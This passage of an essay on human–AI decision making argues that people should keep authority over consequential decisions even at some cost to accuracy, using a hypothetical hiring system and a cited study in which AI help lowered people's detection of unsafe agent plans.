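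In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) argue that people must keep authority over consequential decisions because an AI system cannot be held responsible for harm. A person who can stop a system also offers some protection against failures that no test included, a benefit that an average score on known questions does not measure.

A design can therefore increase human control while reducing accuracy. Suppose a hiring system makes 27 mistakes in 100 decisions by itself and 31 when recruiters can overrule it. The four extra mistakes harm applicants or the employer, but applicants gain someone who can hear an objection, reverse a decision and answer for it. An experiment can measure the loss of accuracy, but whether to accept that loss is a moral and political choice. Applicants should have a say in it, since they bear much of the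 harm either way.

Trading accuracy for human control makes sense only if the control is real. Recruiters who approve every recommendation keep the system's accuracy but add no control. Some designs may even reduce control without improving accuracy much. When Shi and colleagues asked people to judge detailed plans by AI agents, people working without help recognized 89.7% of the unsafe plans. With help from a model, they recognized 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the method.
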